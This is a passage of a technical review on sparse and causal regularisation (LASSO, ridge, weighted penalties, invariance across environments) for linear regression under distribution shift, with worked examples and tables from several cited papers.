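The extension can also undo the solution to Goodman's puzzle. If time t runs from 0 to 100 with the colour change at 50, and z = t + 100e, then the grue rule outputs 1 exactly when z is at least 50 and below 150, so it too depends on a single direction. To prefer green to grue, the learner would need a further restriction, such as allowing only one threshold.

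### Finding a sparse rule

The theorems apply to every sparse rule that fits the data, but they do not show how to find one. Aaronson and colleagues list explicit algorithms for recovering the relevant subspace as an open problem. Their only experiment with an L1 penalty, on census data, illustrates an association between sparsity and accuracy but does not verify the theorem's condition.

The most direct way to fit a sparse linear regression is best subset selection, which tries every set of k features. *Lasso with Latents* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) states that this method predicts well with a number of observations proportional to k log p, where p is the total number of features, however correlated the features are. But the search is slow, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from a thousand. The LASSO is fast, but correlations between features reduce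 its accuracy. *The noise barrier and the large signal bias of the Lasso* (2018) proves that this loss is unavoidable for any set of features and any positive penalty.

### A causal feature that varies more at test

Pathak and Ma show that the LASSO can also fail under covariate shift without correlations. In their test distribution, the features are uncorrelated and have variance one, so the excess OOD error is the sum of the squared errors in the weights.

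Their only restriction on the shift is that no case is more than B times as likely at test as in training. This limits how little the features can vary in training. Take any weighted sum vᵀx that has variance one at test. Reweighting the training data to match the test data multiplies each case by at most B, so

1 = E_test (vᵀx)² ≤ B · E_train (vᵀx)².

Every such sum therefore has a mean square of at least 1/B in training. The bound B plays the same role as 1/r in the theorem on partial overlap.

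With k causal features among p and noise of variance σ², Pathak and Ma prove that the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve is, up to a constant factor,

(σ²B/n) · k · (1 + log(p/k)).

Soft-thresholding the least-squares weights by √(2σ²B(1 + log(p/k))/n) achieves this rate, with an error at most six times the expression above. This works because least squares gives an unbiased estimate of each weight, with a noise variance of at most σ²B/n however the features are correlated. The method requires at least as many observations as features.

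The LASSO does not achieve this rate. In Pathak and Ma's counterexample, there are as many features as observations, the noise has variance 1, and B = √n. All features are uncorrelated. In training, half have variance 1 and the other half 1/√n. The outcome depends on only one of the low-variance features, with a weight of 2.

For n = 10,000, the low variance is 0.01. Sampling noise gives the least-squares weights a standard deviation of 0.01 for the high-variance features and 0.1 for the low-variance ones. Without a penalty, the noise in the 5,000 high-variance weights alone adds 0.5 to the error. Removing most of this error requires a λ well above 0.01. But the LASSO shrinks each weight by up to λ divided by the feature's variance, which is 100λ for the low-variance features. At λ = 0.01, it already shrinks the causal weight from 2 to 1, which adds 1 to the error.

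The best compromise is λ ≈ 0.0034, with an expected error of 0.41. About 0.28 of this is noise from the high-variance features, and 0.12 comes from shrinking the causal weight. More data don't help, because the number of features grows with the sample. The weight on each high-variance feature becomes less noisy, but the noise in all of these weights still adds up to 0.5, and a λ equal to the noise in one of these weights still reduces the causal weight by 1.

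Pathak and Ma prove that the lasso's error stays above a positive constant even if the best λ is chosen for each sample using the true weights. The bound therefore also applies to cross-validation and any other way of choosing λ from the data. In contrast, the optimal error falls towards zero roughly as (log n)/√n. The constant in their proof is only 0.00045, but direct calculation for this example gives an error that levels off at about 0.39.

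As with the drug dose, the failure is hard to detect from the training distribution. At n = 10,000, the usual noise-level penalty is λ = 0.043, and the LASSO drops the causal feature. This adds 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 to the error in training and 4 at test, as much as for a model with no features.

Lecué and Shang (2026), in *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO*, derive how much each causal feature adds to the prediction error on the training distribution when features are uncorrelated and the penalty λ is large enough. Up to constants, a feature strong enough to stay in the model adds λ² divided by its variance, and a weaker one adds its variance times its squared weight. If a feature's variance rises to one at test, its contribution is divided by its training variance in both cases, so the error grows by the largest factor for the features that varied least in training.

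### Standardising the features

Standardising fixes the problem in this example because it makes the cut-off inversely proportional to the feature's standard deviation, just as the sampling noise in a least-squares weight is. The ratio of cut-off to noise is then λ√n/σ for every feature, so a single λ can remove the noise from both groups. At n = 10,000 and λ = 0.031, the cut-off is 0.031 for the high-variance features and 0.31 for the low-variance ones, about three times the noise in each case.

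The table gives the expected excess OOD error in Pathak and Ma's example, with the best fixed penalty or threshold for each method.

| Method | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO on raw features | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| LASSO on standardised features | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Soft-thresholded least squares | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The repair works whenever the features are uncorrelated in the sample. With the noise-level penalty and standardised features, shrinkage reduces each causal weight by at most λ√B. The squared error per causal feature is then at most about 2σ²B(log p)/n, which matches the optimal rate except that it has log p in place of 1 + log(p/k). In this setting, Pathak and Ma's soft-thresholding is also equivalent to a rescaled LASSO, with each feature divided by its variance. Larsson and Wallin studied this scaling for binary features.

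For uncorrelated features, Pathak and Ma's bound rules out only the forms of the LASSO that leave features on their original scales, although they describe it as ruling out all forms. Since most software users routinely standardise features, the counterexample is a stronger argument for standardising than against the LASSO.

Standardising does not fix the problem when a combination of features varies little because the features are correlated. In the severity-score example, every feature already has variance one, but the score minus its prediction from the ten measurements has a variance of only 0.1. With a thousand observations, soft-thresholding the least-squares weights at Pathak and Ma's level gives an excess OOD error of about 0.45, compared with 4.3 for the LASSO and 0.03 for ordinary least squares. Nearly all of the 0.45 comes from the threshold shrinking each causal weight by 0.21.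 Least squares does best because ten of the eleven features are causal, so there is almost nothing to remove.

The LASSO also has trouble with two nearly identical features. Kelner and colleagues note that if all the other features are independent, the LASSO with standard scaling may need a number of observations proportional to p, the number of features, to learn the difference between the two weights, even without noise.

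Kelner and colleagues use the correlations between features to choose how to rescale them. Their algorithm estimates how much of each feature's variance a sparse combination of the other features cannot explain. It lowers the penalty on any feature for which this amount is small, and repeats until no such feature remains. When h hidden variables create the correlations, the rescaled LASSO needs about (k² + h) log p observations. Kelner and colleagues also give evidence, based on an unproved conjecture, that no fast algorithm can do much better than k² in general. The hidden variables in their model affect only the features. If one also affected the outcome, the method would converge to weights that include its influence, as least squares does.

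### Using unlabelled test data

Standardising uses only training variances. If unlabelled test data are available, importance weighting is more direct. It weights each training case by its probability at test divided by its probability in training, so that weighted averages match the test distribution. In the LASSO, this would replace the training variance in the cut-off with the test variance. For the drug dose, whose standard deviation is 0.1 at the first hospital and 1 at the second, the raw cut-off would fall from 100λ to λ.

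Lin, Shi and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares*, apply importance weighting to partial least squares, which compresses many correlated features into a few components. Their simulations used 1,000 features, 800 labelled training cases and 800 unlabelled test cases. When they used the true importance weights, the weighted and unweighted versions gave the same results without shift, and the weighted version's advantage grew with the size of the shift.

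Importance weighting needs training cases that resemble the test cases. If the doses at both hospitals are normally distributed, the few patients at the first hospital with unusual doses can get enormous weights, and the variance of the weights can be infinite, in which case the LASSO fit would depend mostly on those patients.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, assume that the true coefficients lie in a known ellipsoid, so many can be non-zero, and that the covariance matrices of the training and test features are known. The best method then applies a linear transformation, which depends on both matrices, to the best estimator for the training distribution, without weighting individual cases. The right amount of shrinkage in each direction therefore depends on the test distribution, but the ordinary LASSO and ridge penalties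 do not.

Both approaches assume that the relation between features and outcome stays the same. A hidden cause might link tidal range to the brightness of the night on one coast but not on another. Reweighting the nights from the first coast would match their distribution of tidal ranges to that of the second, but tidal range would still predict brightness in the reweighted data.

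## Setting the penalty without data from the test distribution

Importance weighting needs at least some unlabelled cases from the test distribution. Without them, an analyst has to set the penalty from training data and from assumptions about what might change. The analyst chooses both the overall strength λ and how to divide the penalty among the features.

### What cross-validation can detect

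Most analysts choose λ by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, ten parts, fit the model to nine of them at each candidate λ, and measure the error on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then keep the λ with the lowest average error. Weight on a chance correlation in the nine parts raises the error on the tenth, where that correlation is usually absent, but weight on a correlation due to a hidden cause lowers the error because that correlation is present in all ten parts.

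One example has two causal features with weights of 1, a hundred other features, noise of variance 1 and a thousand observations. All features are uncorrelated. If the hundred features are irrelevant, the LASSO's expected error on new data from the training distribution is lowest at λ ≈ 0.054, where the excess OOD error is only 0.01. If hidden causes give each of the hundred features a weight of 0.1, the in-distribution error is lowest at a λ below 0.001, because any larger penalty removes signal that predicts the outcome. The excess OOD error is then 1.10, compared with 0.08 at the noise-level penalty of 0.096.

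As the sample grows, the best in-distribution λ falls to zero for the LASSO and ridge alike.

### Estimating the strength of hidden confounding

In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) keeps a ridge or LASSO penalty even with unlimited data, and sets λ from an estimate of how strongly hidden causes distort the weights. In his model, the features and the noise ε are correlated because they are random mixtures of the same independent hidden sources. The outcome is still y = βᵀx + ε. At test time, an intervention sets the features, which removes their correlation with ε. Every feature can be both causal and confounded, so there is no separate group of spurious features.

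Let g be the vector of covariances between the features and the noise. With unlimited data, the least-squares weights differ from β by Σ⁻¹g. If the noise mixes the sources with random coefficients of variance σ_c², then g has mean zero and covariance matrix σ_c²Σ. Chance covariances in a sample of n observations also have mean zero, with covariance matrix (σ²/n)Σ. The two kinds of error have the same form, so a penalty that reduces one also reduces the other. Janzing proves that the match is exact when there are as many hidden sources as observations and the corresponding random quantities have the same distributions.

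The same Bayesian argument then justifies a penalty in both cases. Suppose the causal weights come from a distribution with density proportional to exp(−|βⱼ|/s), so that their average size is s, and the mixing coefficients are normal. In the scaling used here, the LASSO gives the most probable causal weights at

λ = σ_c²/s.

If the causal weights are normal with variance τ², ridge does so at λ = σ_c²/τ². Neither value shrinks as data accumulate.

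Using this requires estimating the confounding from the training data. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, so their sum and difference, scaled to unit length, have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Confounding adds a random error to the weight on each direction, with a variance inversely proportional to the variance of that direction. The error variance is therefore nineteen times as large for the difference as for the sum. Causal weights drawn without regard to the correlations show no such pattern. With many features, least-squares weights that concentrate in low-variance directions are evidence of confounding.

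Janzing's algorithm, ConCorr, uses this pattern to estimate a confounding strength between 0 and 1, defined as

‖b − β‖² / (‖b − β‖² + ‖β‖²),

where b holds the least-squares weights and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. It multiplies ‖b‖² by one minus the confounding strength to estimate ‖β‖², then chooses the λ at which the penalised weights have that estimated length.

The method cannot work when the features are uncorrelated and standardised, because every direction then has the same variance, so it would not help with the hundred weak spurious features above. Janzing warns that standardising uncorrelated features would entirely spoil the estimate and leaves the choice of scale to the user.

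He tested ConCorr on simulated data with 30 features, 30 hidden sources and 1,000 observations. He scored each fit by the formula above, with the fitted weights in place of the least-squares ones, so a model with all weights at zero scores 0.5. The preprint of *Causal Regularization* counts a run as a success if the fit scores better than both least squares and the all-zero model by a set margin, and as a failure if it scores worse than either by that margin. With ridge, ConCorr succeeded in 69% of runs and failed in 8%, while cross-validation succeeded in 8% and failed in 56%. With the LASSO, ConCorr succeeded in 55% of runs, and cross-validation failed in 54%. The simulated causal weights were normally distributed, which suits ridge better than the LASSO.

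The evidence from real data is more limited. In one experiment, a webcam supplied a nine-pixel image to a laptop screen, and a light sensor faced the screen. A random voltage controlled two lamps, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. Janzing hid this voltage from the algorithm. Across twelve datasets, ConCorr clearly improved on cross-validation in three and was never worse. In a dataset on red wine, he removed alcohol, which strongly predicts taste ratings and correlates with other ingredients, and treated the weights from the full regression as the truth. Least squares and cross-validation both scored about 0.8, ConCorr with ridge 0.45 and with the LASSO 0.35. These scores correspond to squared errors of 4, 0.82 and 0.54 relative to ‖β‖², against 1 for the all-zero model. Setting every weight to zero would therefore have achieved most of the improvement over least squares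 and done nearly as well as ridge.

Janzing points out that a single omitted ingredient also violates the assumption of many hidden sources. He cautions against using his results to justify inferring causes by penalising heavily.

### When the best causal penalty is weaker

Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, work out how the best ridge penalty under intervention differs from the best one on the training distribution. They assume uncorrelated features of variance one. Let b be the least-squares weights in the population limit, so that b − β is the part due to hidden causes. Their measure of confounding is

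ζ = Σ bⱼ(bⱼ − βⱼ) / Σ bⱼ²,

where Σ here means a sum over features. Ridge multiplies every least-squares weight by 1/(1 + λ), and the excess error is lowest when this factor equals 1 − ζ. For ζ between 0 and 1, the best penalty is therefore

λ = ζ/(1 − ζ).

With two causal weights of 1 and a hundred spurious weights of 0.1, ζ is one third and the best λ is one half.

With limited data, the best in-distribution ridge penalty λ is the number of features per observation divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. For 300 features, 30,000 observations and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, it is 0.002. If ζ is one half, the best λ under intervention is about 1, roughly 500 times as large. Vankadara and colleagues prove that the causally best ridge penalty increases with ζ and is larger than the in-distribution one whenever ζ is positive.

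When ζ is negative, the order reverses. Suppose doctors give sicker patients higher doses of a drug, and severity is missing from the data. The drug's true weight on recovery is 1, but least squares gives it 0.5 because sicker patients recover less. Any shrinkage moves the weight further from the truth. The best ridge penalty is λ = −½, which doubles the weight. Vankadara and colleagues consider negative ζ less relevant in practice, because ζ lies between 0 and 1 if there are many features and the effects of the hidden causes are unrelated to the causal weights. The second condition fails when doctors prescribe according to need.

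These theorems cover only ridge, but a similar test for the LASSO follows from soft-thresholding. If all the least-squares weights are non-zero, a small L1 penalty reduces the excess error exactly when

Σ sign(bⱼ)(bⱼ − βⱼ) > 0.

This is the condition for positive ζ with each weight replaced by its sign, so small weights count as much as large ones. If we add ten spurious features with weights of 0.1 to the drug example, the sum for ridge is −0.25 + 0.1, which is negative, so any positive ridge penalty increases the error. The sum for the LASSO is −0.5 + 1, which is positive, but the LASSO helps only slightly. At the best λ, 0.045, it reduces the error from 0.35 to 0.33.

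### Tuned ridge and reliance on spurious features

Ridge can also shift weight onto spurious features that correlate only with the causes, as it did with the stand-in. Cross-validation on a finite sample can cause this, because it chooses a positive λ to reduce sampling noise.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a general version of this for ridge. It measures reliance on spurious features by replacing a case's core (causal) features with those of an unrelated case and computing the covariance between the new prediction and the original label. If the data are normal, the core features are uncorrelated with variance one, and there are enough observations per feature, then the λ that minimises in-distribution loss lies in a range where this reliance is positive and increases with λ. The proof uses formulas for the loss and the reliance that become exact as the numbers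 of features and observations grow together.

Relying more on a spurious feature does not always increase OOD error. The stand-in again has a correlation of 0.9 with a single cause of weight 1, now with 100 observations and noise of variance 1. Ridge has its lowest in-distribution error at λ ≈ 0.02, where the average weight on the stand-in is 0.08. The least-squares weight on the stand-in averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.23 across samples, which ridge reduces. If the two features are uncorrelated at test time, the expected excess OOD error falls from about 0.105 under least squares to 0.089 under ridge at λ = 0.02. In this example, cross-validation chooses a λ that is almost the best for the shifted data too.

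There is no matching theorem for the LASSO, and the result could not apply to it unchanged, because the LASSO can keep the coefficients of such features at zero when the irrepresentable condition holds.

### Penalties based on estimated causal effects

A single λ treats a cause and an effect of the outcome alike. The alternative is to give each feature its own penalty rate vⱼ and minimise

½ · mean (y − bᵀx)² + λ · (v₁|b₁| + v₂|b₂| + …).

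The adaptive LASSO has this form, but it gives lower rates to features with larger initial weights, so it penalises strong spurious features lightly. Bahadori and colleagues (2017), in a paper also called *Causal Regularization*, instead set the rates using a causality score for each feature, computed from that feature and the outcome alone. A feature that looks less causal gets a larger penalty. The method has to detect hidden common causes as well as the direction of causation, and Bahadori and colleagues criticise an earlier score that only distinguished causes from effects. They prefer a graded penalty to first deleting every feature that scores below a cut-off, because a graded penalty lets the analyst trade causal plausibility against predictive accuracy.

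The scores do not have to be perfect. In the earlier example with y = x + ε and s = y + η, different penalty rates change the weights of the cause x and the effect s to

b_x = ½ − λ(3v_x − v_s)/2 and b_s = ½ − λ(v_s − v_x)/2.

The effect leaves the model before the cause only if the effect's rate is more than twice the cause's. If a score ranks the two features correctly but gives them similar rates, the cause still leaves first. When the effect's rate is r times the cause's, with r > 2, the cause still has a weight of 1 − 1/(r − 1) when the effect leaves. For r = 3 this weight is 0.5 and the excess OOD error is 0.25, compared with 1 for least squares. For r = 11 the weight is 0.9 and the error is 0.01.

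*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar et al., 2023) uses the estimated size of each effect rather than a score. It first estimates how much each attribute causally affects the label, then penalises a classifier when changing the attribute affects its output by a different amount. In a linear model, this pulls each weight towards its estimated causal effect instead of towards zero, so it can avoid the shrinkage that leaves part of the label for spurious features to explain. The paper reports theoretical and experimental evidence that the method tolerates errors in the estimates, but making those estimates requires assumptions about which variables confound the effect.

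*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026), a method for medical data, uses a causal graph inferred from the data to mark features as causal or non-causal. It then penalises each non-causal feature's contribution to each prediction, measured as the feature's value times the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature. In a linear model that slope is the feature's weight, bⱼ, so the average penalty on a non-causal feature is |bⱼ| times the feature's mean absolute value. This is a weighted L1 penalty that exempts the presumed causes, as in Hong and colleagues' set-up, except that here an algorithm identifies the causes.

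### Penalties based on variation between environments

Training data often come from several hospitals, years or regions. If a feature's relation to the outcome differs between them, it may well differ again at test. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, turn this into a weighted L1 penalty. In each environment, they regress the outcome on one feature at a time. Let a_{e,j} be the slope for feature j in environment e, a_j the slope in the pooled data, and d²_{e,j} the feature's variance in that environment. The penalty rate is

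vⱼ = √(mean over environments of d²_{e,j} · (a_{e,j} − a_j)²).

A feature with the same slope everywhere has a rate of zero. The fit minimises half the mean squared error on the pooled data plus λ times the sum of vⱼ|bⱼ|.

Two features from an example by Gu and colleagues show the effect. In both environments, x₁ has variance one and causes the outcome, y = x₁ + ε, where the noise ε also has variance one. The spurious feature x₂ is an effect of y. It equals ⅔y plus noise in the first environment and ½y plus noise in the second, with the noise scaled to keep the variance of x₂ at one. The slope for x₁ is 1 in both environments, so v₁ = 0. The slopes for x₂ are 4/3 and 1, so v₂ = 1/6.

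In the pooled data, the features' covariances with the outcome are 1 and 7/6, and their correlation is 7/12. A plain LASSO subtracts 12λ/19 from both least-squares weights. The weighted version gives

b₁ = (46 + 14λ)/95 and b₂ = (84 − 24λ)/95.

The table shows the excess OOD error if x₂ keeps its variance at test but becomes independent of everything else.

| Method | Weight on cause | Weight on spurious feature | Excess OOD error |
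|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| LASSO, λ = 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| LASSO, λ = 0.77 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Weighted LASSO, λ = 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Weighted LASSO, λ = 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The plain LASSO drops the causal feature at λ = 0.77 and keeps the spurious feature until λ = 1.17. Its lowest error, 0.98, is about the same as the error from predicting the mean. The weighted LASSO drops the spurious feature at λ = 3.5 and recovers the causal feature's true weight.

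Gu and colleagues also give the penalty a worst-case interpretation. The weighted LASSO maximises the reduction in squared error, relative to predicting the mean, that is guaranteed across a set of distributions. The set contains every distribution that has the same feature covariances as the pooled data and in which each feature's covariance with the outcome is within λvⱼ of its pooled value. The plain LASSO sets every vⱼ to 1, so it allows the same amount of change for a cause as for a spurious feature. In the example, λ = 3.5 allows the covariance between the spurious feature x₂ and the outcome to fall from 1.17 to 0.58. At 0.58, x₂ adds nothing to the prediction, because this is the covariance it would have if its only link to the outcome ran through the cause.

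Comparing one slope at a time works when the causes are uncorrelated, but otherwise a true cause can look unstable. Suppose two causes with weights of 1 are uncorrelated in one environment and have a correlation of 0.5 in the other. Each cause then has an individual slope of 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, which gives it a penalty rate of 0.25. Regressing on both causes together gives weights of 1 in both environments. Gu and colleagues therefore let vⱼ be the smallest variation in prediction found in any group that contains feature j, up to a chosen group size. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so the search is manageable only for small groups.

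Gu and colleagues prove that a large enough λ recovers the causal weights in the population limit under three conditions. The noise must be uncorrelated with the causes in every environment, each cause must belong to a small group with stable weights, and adding any spurious feature (one correlated with the noise) to any group must make that group's weights vary between environments. The required λ is the largest ratio, across the spurious features, of average covariance with the noise to vⱼ. In the example this is (7/12)/(1/6) = 3.5. If the spurious link is the same in two hospitals, vⱼ is zero and no λ removes the feature. Irrelevant features also have rates near zero, so Gu and colleagues add an ordinary L1 penalty when there are many features.

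In the population limit, cross-validation on the pooled training data would again set the penalty strength λ to zero. Gu and colleagues instead use a separate validation environment, which must differ from training in some relevant way but need not be the test distribution. A very large λ isn't always best. For example, if cows stand on grass in 95% of photographs in one environment and 70% in another, the invariant model ignores the background, even though the background would still help wherever the share exceeds 50%.

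In tests on real data, they tuned every method on the validation environment. One task was predicting the daily returns of two property stocks from those of other stocks, with two blocks of a hundred days for training and four later blocks for testing. In the worst test block, the weighted method explained an average of 13% and 5% of the variance for the two stocks, while the LASSO's averages were −20% and −2%, which is worse than always predicting zero. On climate data, with 1950 and 2000 for training, 2010 for validation and 2020 for testing, the weighted method's error was 2.5% to 4% lower than the LASSO's on four measurements. The climate gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, and neither dataset has known causal weights.

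### Using the differences themselves

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, also use several environments, but they allow hidden causes of both the features and the outcome. They assume that the equations linking the variables stay the same and that environments differ only through extra disturbances to the features. These disturbances are unrelated to the existing noise and never act directly on the outcome. The covariance between each feature and the outcome's noise is then the same in every environment, so it cancels when one environment's covariances are subtracted from another's.

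Suppose a feature has a true weight of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the noise. Its variance is 1 in one environment and 3 in another. Its covariances with the outcome are 1.5 and 3.5, so least squares gives weights of 1.5 and 1.17, both wrong. The covariance with the outcome rises by 2 and the variance by 2, and their ratio is the true weight, 1. With several features, the estimator is

b = G⁻¹z,

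where G is the difference between the two feature covariance matrices and z is the difference between the lists of covariances with the outcome. Rothenhäusler and colleagues add a regularised version for high-dimensional data.

The invariance-guided penalty and causal Dantzig each fail on the other's example. The invariance-guided penalty would penalise this confounded cause because its least-squares weight varies between environments. In the two-environment example by Gu and colleagues, the equation for the effect changes from ⅔y to ½y, which violates causal Dantzig's assumption. Causal Dantzig then gives the spurious feature a weight of 0 but the cause a weight of 2. Its errors were also 12% to 23% higher than the plain LASSO's on all four climate measurements.

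### Computational limits

If small groups of features aren't enough, one could search all groups for those with the same weights in every environment, but a hundred features form about 10³⁰ groups. Gu and colleagues prove that no fast method can always replace this search, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Even with two environments and exact covariances, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty group of features has the same non-zero least-squares weights in both.

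The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a regression problem. The goal in 3SAT is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes seven features, one for each way of satisfying it, and one extra feature is added to the whole problem. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and every least-squares weight is 1, whichever set of features is used. In the second, features that represent contradictory choices are correlated, which moves their weights away from 1. A set has stable weights only if it contains the extra feature and exactly one feature for each clause, with no contradictions between them, so any such set gives a solution to the puzzle.

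The problem stays hard even when the causal weights are identifiable, though under a slightly weaker notion of hardness that allows randomised reductions. It is also hard to solve even approximately. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a relative prediction error below 1/(20p) for p features whenever a stable set exists, and a refined construction rules out weaker guarantees too. Ordinary sparse regression is easier because the LASSO can predict reasonably well even when it selects the wrong features. These hardness results describe the worst case, and the method by Gu and colleagues is efficient when the causes can be identified from small groups.

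Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, find a different kind of barrier for randomly sampled data. They assume there is a prediction problem with one sparse, predictive combination of features that exhaustive search can find from a moderate sample but no efficient algorithm can. They then add a spurious feature equal to the outcome times a number that differs between environments, plus noise. Any efficient method for recovering the invariant combination would also solve the original problem, so under their assumption no such method exists.

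This is weaker evidence that spurious features themselves make learning hard. The added feature can be identified because its covariance with the outcome changes. The only hard part is finding the predictive combination, which was already hard without the spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption does not follow from known hardness results, and they exclude the simple linear case in which each feature's covariance with the outcome reveals the combination.

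Their statistical results apply more directly to choosing which data to collect. In a linear model with normal data, where environments shift the spurious features by different multiples of the outcome, the number of observations needed per environment is inversely proportional to the number of environments and to the square of the difference between them. Doubling the difference therefore reduces the observations needed per environment as much as quadrupling the number of environments, provided that the differences cover every spurious direction. If the environments do not differ in their spurious links, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features.

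## Experiments with planted spurious features

In most real datasets, nobody knows which features are spurious. An experimenter can instead add a spurious feature to the training data and break its link to the outcome in the test data. The weight on the planted feature then shows how far the model relies on it, and the test error shows how much that reliance harms its predictions. But the experimenter also chooses how the planted feature correlates with the others, and that choice largely determines whether the LASSO removes it. Such experiments can show whether training in practice reaches the exact solution, and what happens with images and text, but not how often a penalty would help on real data.

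### One shortcut, built in three ways

Hong and colleagues ran the most direct test of an L1 penalty. Their outcome is

Y = 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂,

with no noise. The four causes are independent and have variance one. The analyst knows that C₁ and C₂ are causes and exempts them from the penalty, which applies only to U₁, U₂ and a shortcut S. The inputs are standardised. The penalty strength is 0.001, which in the scaling used here means λ = 0.0005 for L1 and 0.001 for ridge. In training, the shortcut takes one of three forms:

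- S = 1.5C₁ − ½C₂
- S = −½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂
- S = Y plus noise of variance one

At test, S is random and unrelated to everything else.

In the first two set-ups, as in Hong and colleagues' second proposition, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. With such a small λ, the L1 solution is very close to the set whose penalised weights have the smallest sum of absolute values.

When S depends only on the known causes, the true weights have an L1 penalty of 1 + 2 = 3. Any weight on S increases this penalty, while C₁ and C₂ are exempt and can supply the same information without increasing it. L1 should therefore remove S, and in the experiment it did. Ridge and the other penalties also succeeded.

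This success depends on exempting the weights on C₁ and C₂ from the penalty. An ordinary LASSO would penalise them too, and their absolute values sum to 4.5. A weight of 2.5 on C₁ and 1.58 on the standardised shortcut fits equally well, with a sum of only 4.08. The ordinary LASSO would therefore return this second fit, which would have an excess OOD error of 5.

The second shortcut contains everything in the outcome except 4C₁, so Y = 4C₁ + S. The true weights on U₁ and U₂ still have an L1 norm of 3, but a single weight of 2.29 on the standardised shortcut replaces both. L1 therefore moves all of their weight onto S, as Hong and colleagues found. The excess error is 10.5, about twice the error from using the known causes alone. Ridge splits the weight between S and the unidentified causes and has an excess error of 2.5. This shortcut is a small version of the severity score and violates the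 irrepresentable condition in the same way.

Hong and colleagues report that L1 and ridge also fail in the third set-up, and they suggest this is because S correlates strongly with the outcome. The L1 penalties don't explain this failure. A model that uses only S has a mean squared error of about 0.96 in training, because of the noise in S. The true weights have no error, and their penalty adds only 0.003 to the loss. With standardised inputs, the exact L1 solution gives S a weight of zero at every λ.

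Incomplete training could explain the result. Hong and colleagues trained their models over repeated passes through the data. If they used gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, and started from zero, training would first divide the weight equally between S and the true causes, because S has a correlation of 0.98 with the outcome Y. It would then move the weight off S almost ninety times more slowly. Stopping too soon would leave a large weight on S under any weak penalty. Alternatively, S may have been almost an exact copy of Y and kept its original scale. A weight of 1 on S would then replace weights whose absolute values sum to 3. This would fit Hong and colleagues' description of the shortcut and output as perfectly correlated in their synthetic data.

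One method, causal effect regularisation, succeeded in all three set-ups. Here it means a ridge penalty that grows as a feature's estimated effect on the outcome shrinks. Hong and colleagues set the effects by hand instead of estimating them, to keep estimation errors from influencing the comparison. They used 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so their formula penalises the squared weight on S a million times as heavily as the others. The success shows that a penalty can remove a feature that the analyst already knows to be spurious.

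Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small neural network, penalising the weights in its ten-unit first layer. The penalties no longer worked reliably, even when S depended only on known causes. They suggest that depth weakens the penalty and recommend simpler models. A likely mechanism is that the network rescales its weights. With the common ReLU activation, it can halve every weight entering a unit and double the weights leaving it without changing its predictions. This reduces a penalty on the first layer, but the model relies on S as much as before.

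### A penalty that favours known causes

Hong and colleagues also tested EYE, short for "expert yielded estimates". Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, designed it for medical models, so that among highly correlated features a model would prefer those that doctors know affect the outcome. Let a be the sum of the absolute weights on the features that experts have not identified, and q the sum of the squared weights on those they have. The EYE penalty is

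a + √(a² + q).

If a feature that experts have identified is identical to one they have not, this penalty is smallest when the identified feature carries all the weight. If experts have identified several identical features, those features share the weight equally. The penalty is twice the LASSO penalty when experts have identified no features, and the square root of the sum of squared weights when they have identified all of them.

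Wang and colleagues considered leaving the known features unpenalised, as Hong and colleagues do for L1 and ridge, but rejected this because it would bias the model towards the experts' choices even where the data conflict with those choices.

On two patient-risk prediction tasks, Wang and colleagues compared each model's feature ranking with established risk factors, using average precision, which is high when those factors rank near the top. EYE scored about ten times as high as the next most credible model on one task and twice as high on the other, while still predicting well. This is evidence that EYE's rankings agree with medical knowledge, but it does not show how the models would perform after a distribution shift.

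### Varying the link to an unidentified cause

In another experiment, Hong and colleagues used a shortcut that combines a known cause C with an unidentified cause U, and varied the shortcut's correlation with U. The table shows their test errors. The values in parentheses and the δ column come from a reconstruction of the experiment.

| Correlation of U and S | Inferred δ | No penalty | L1 | Ridge | EYE |
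|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 0.20 (0.20) |
| 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0 (0) | 0.18 (0.19) | 0.71 (0.73) |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0 (0) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.57 (1.62) |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0 (0) | 1.02 (1.04) | 2.80 (2.86) |
| 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 (0) | 1.32 (1.34) | 4.30 (4.38) |
| 0.41 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 (undetermined) | 1.48 (1.50) | 5.89 (6.00) |

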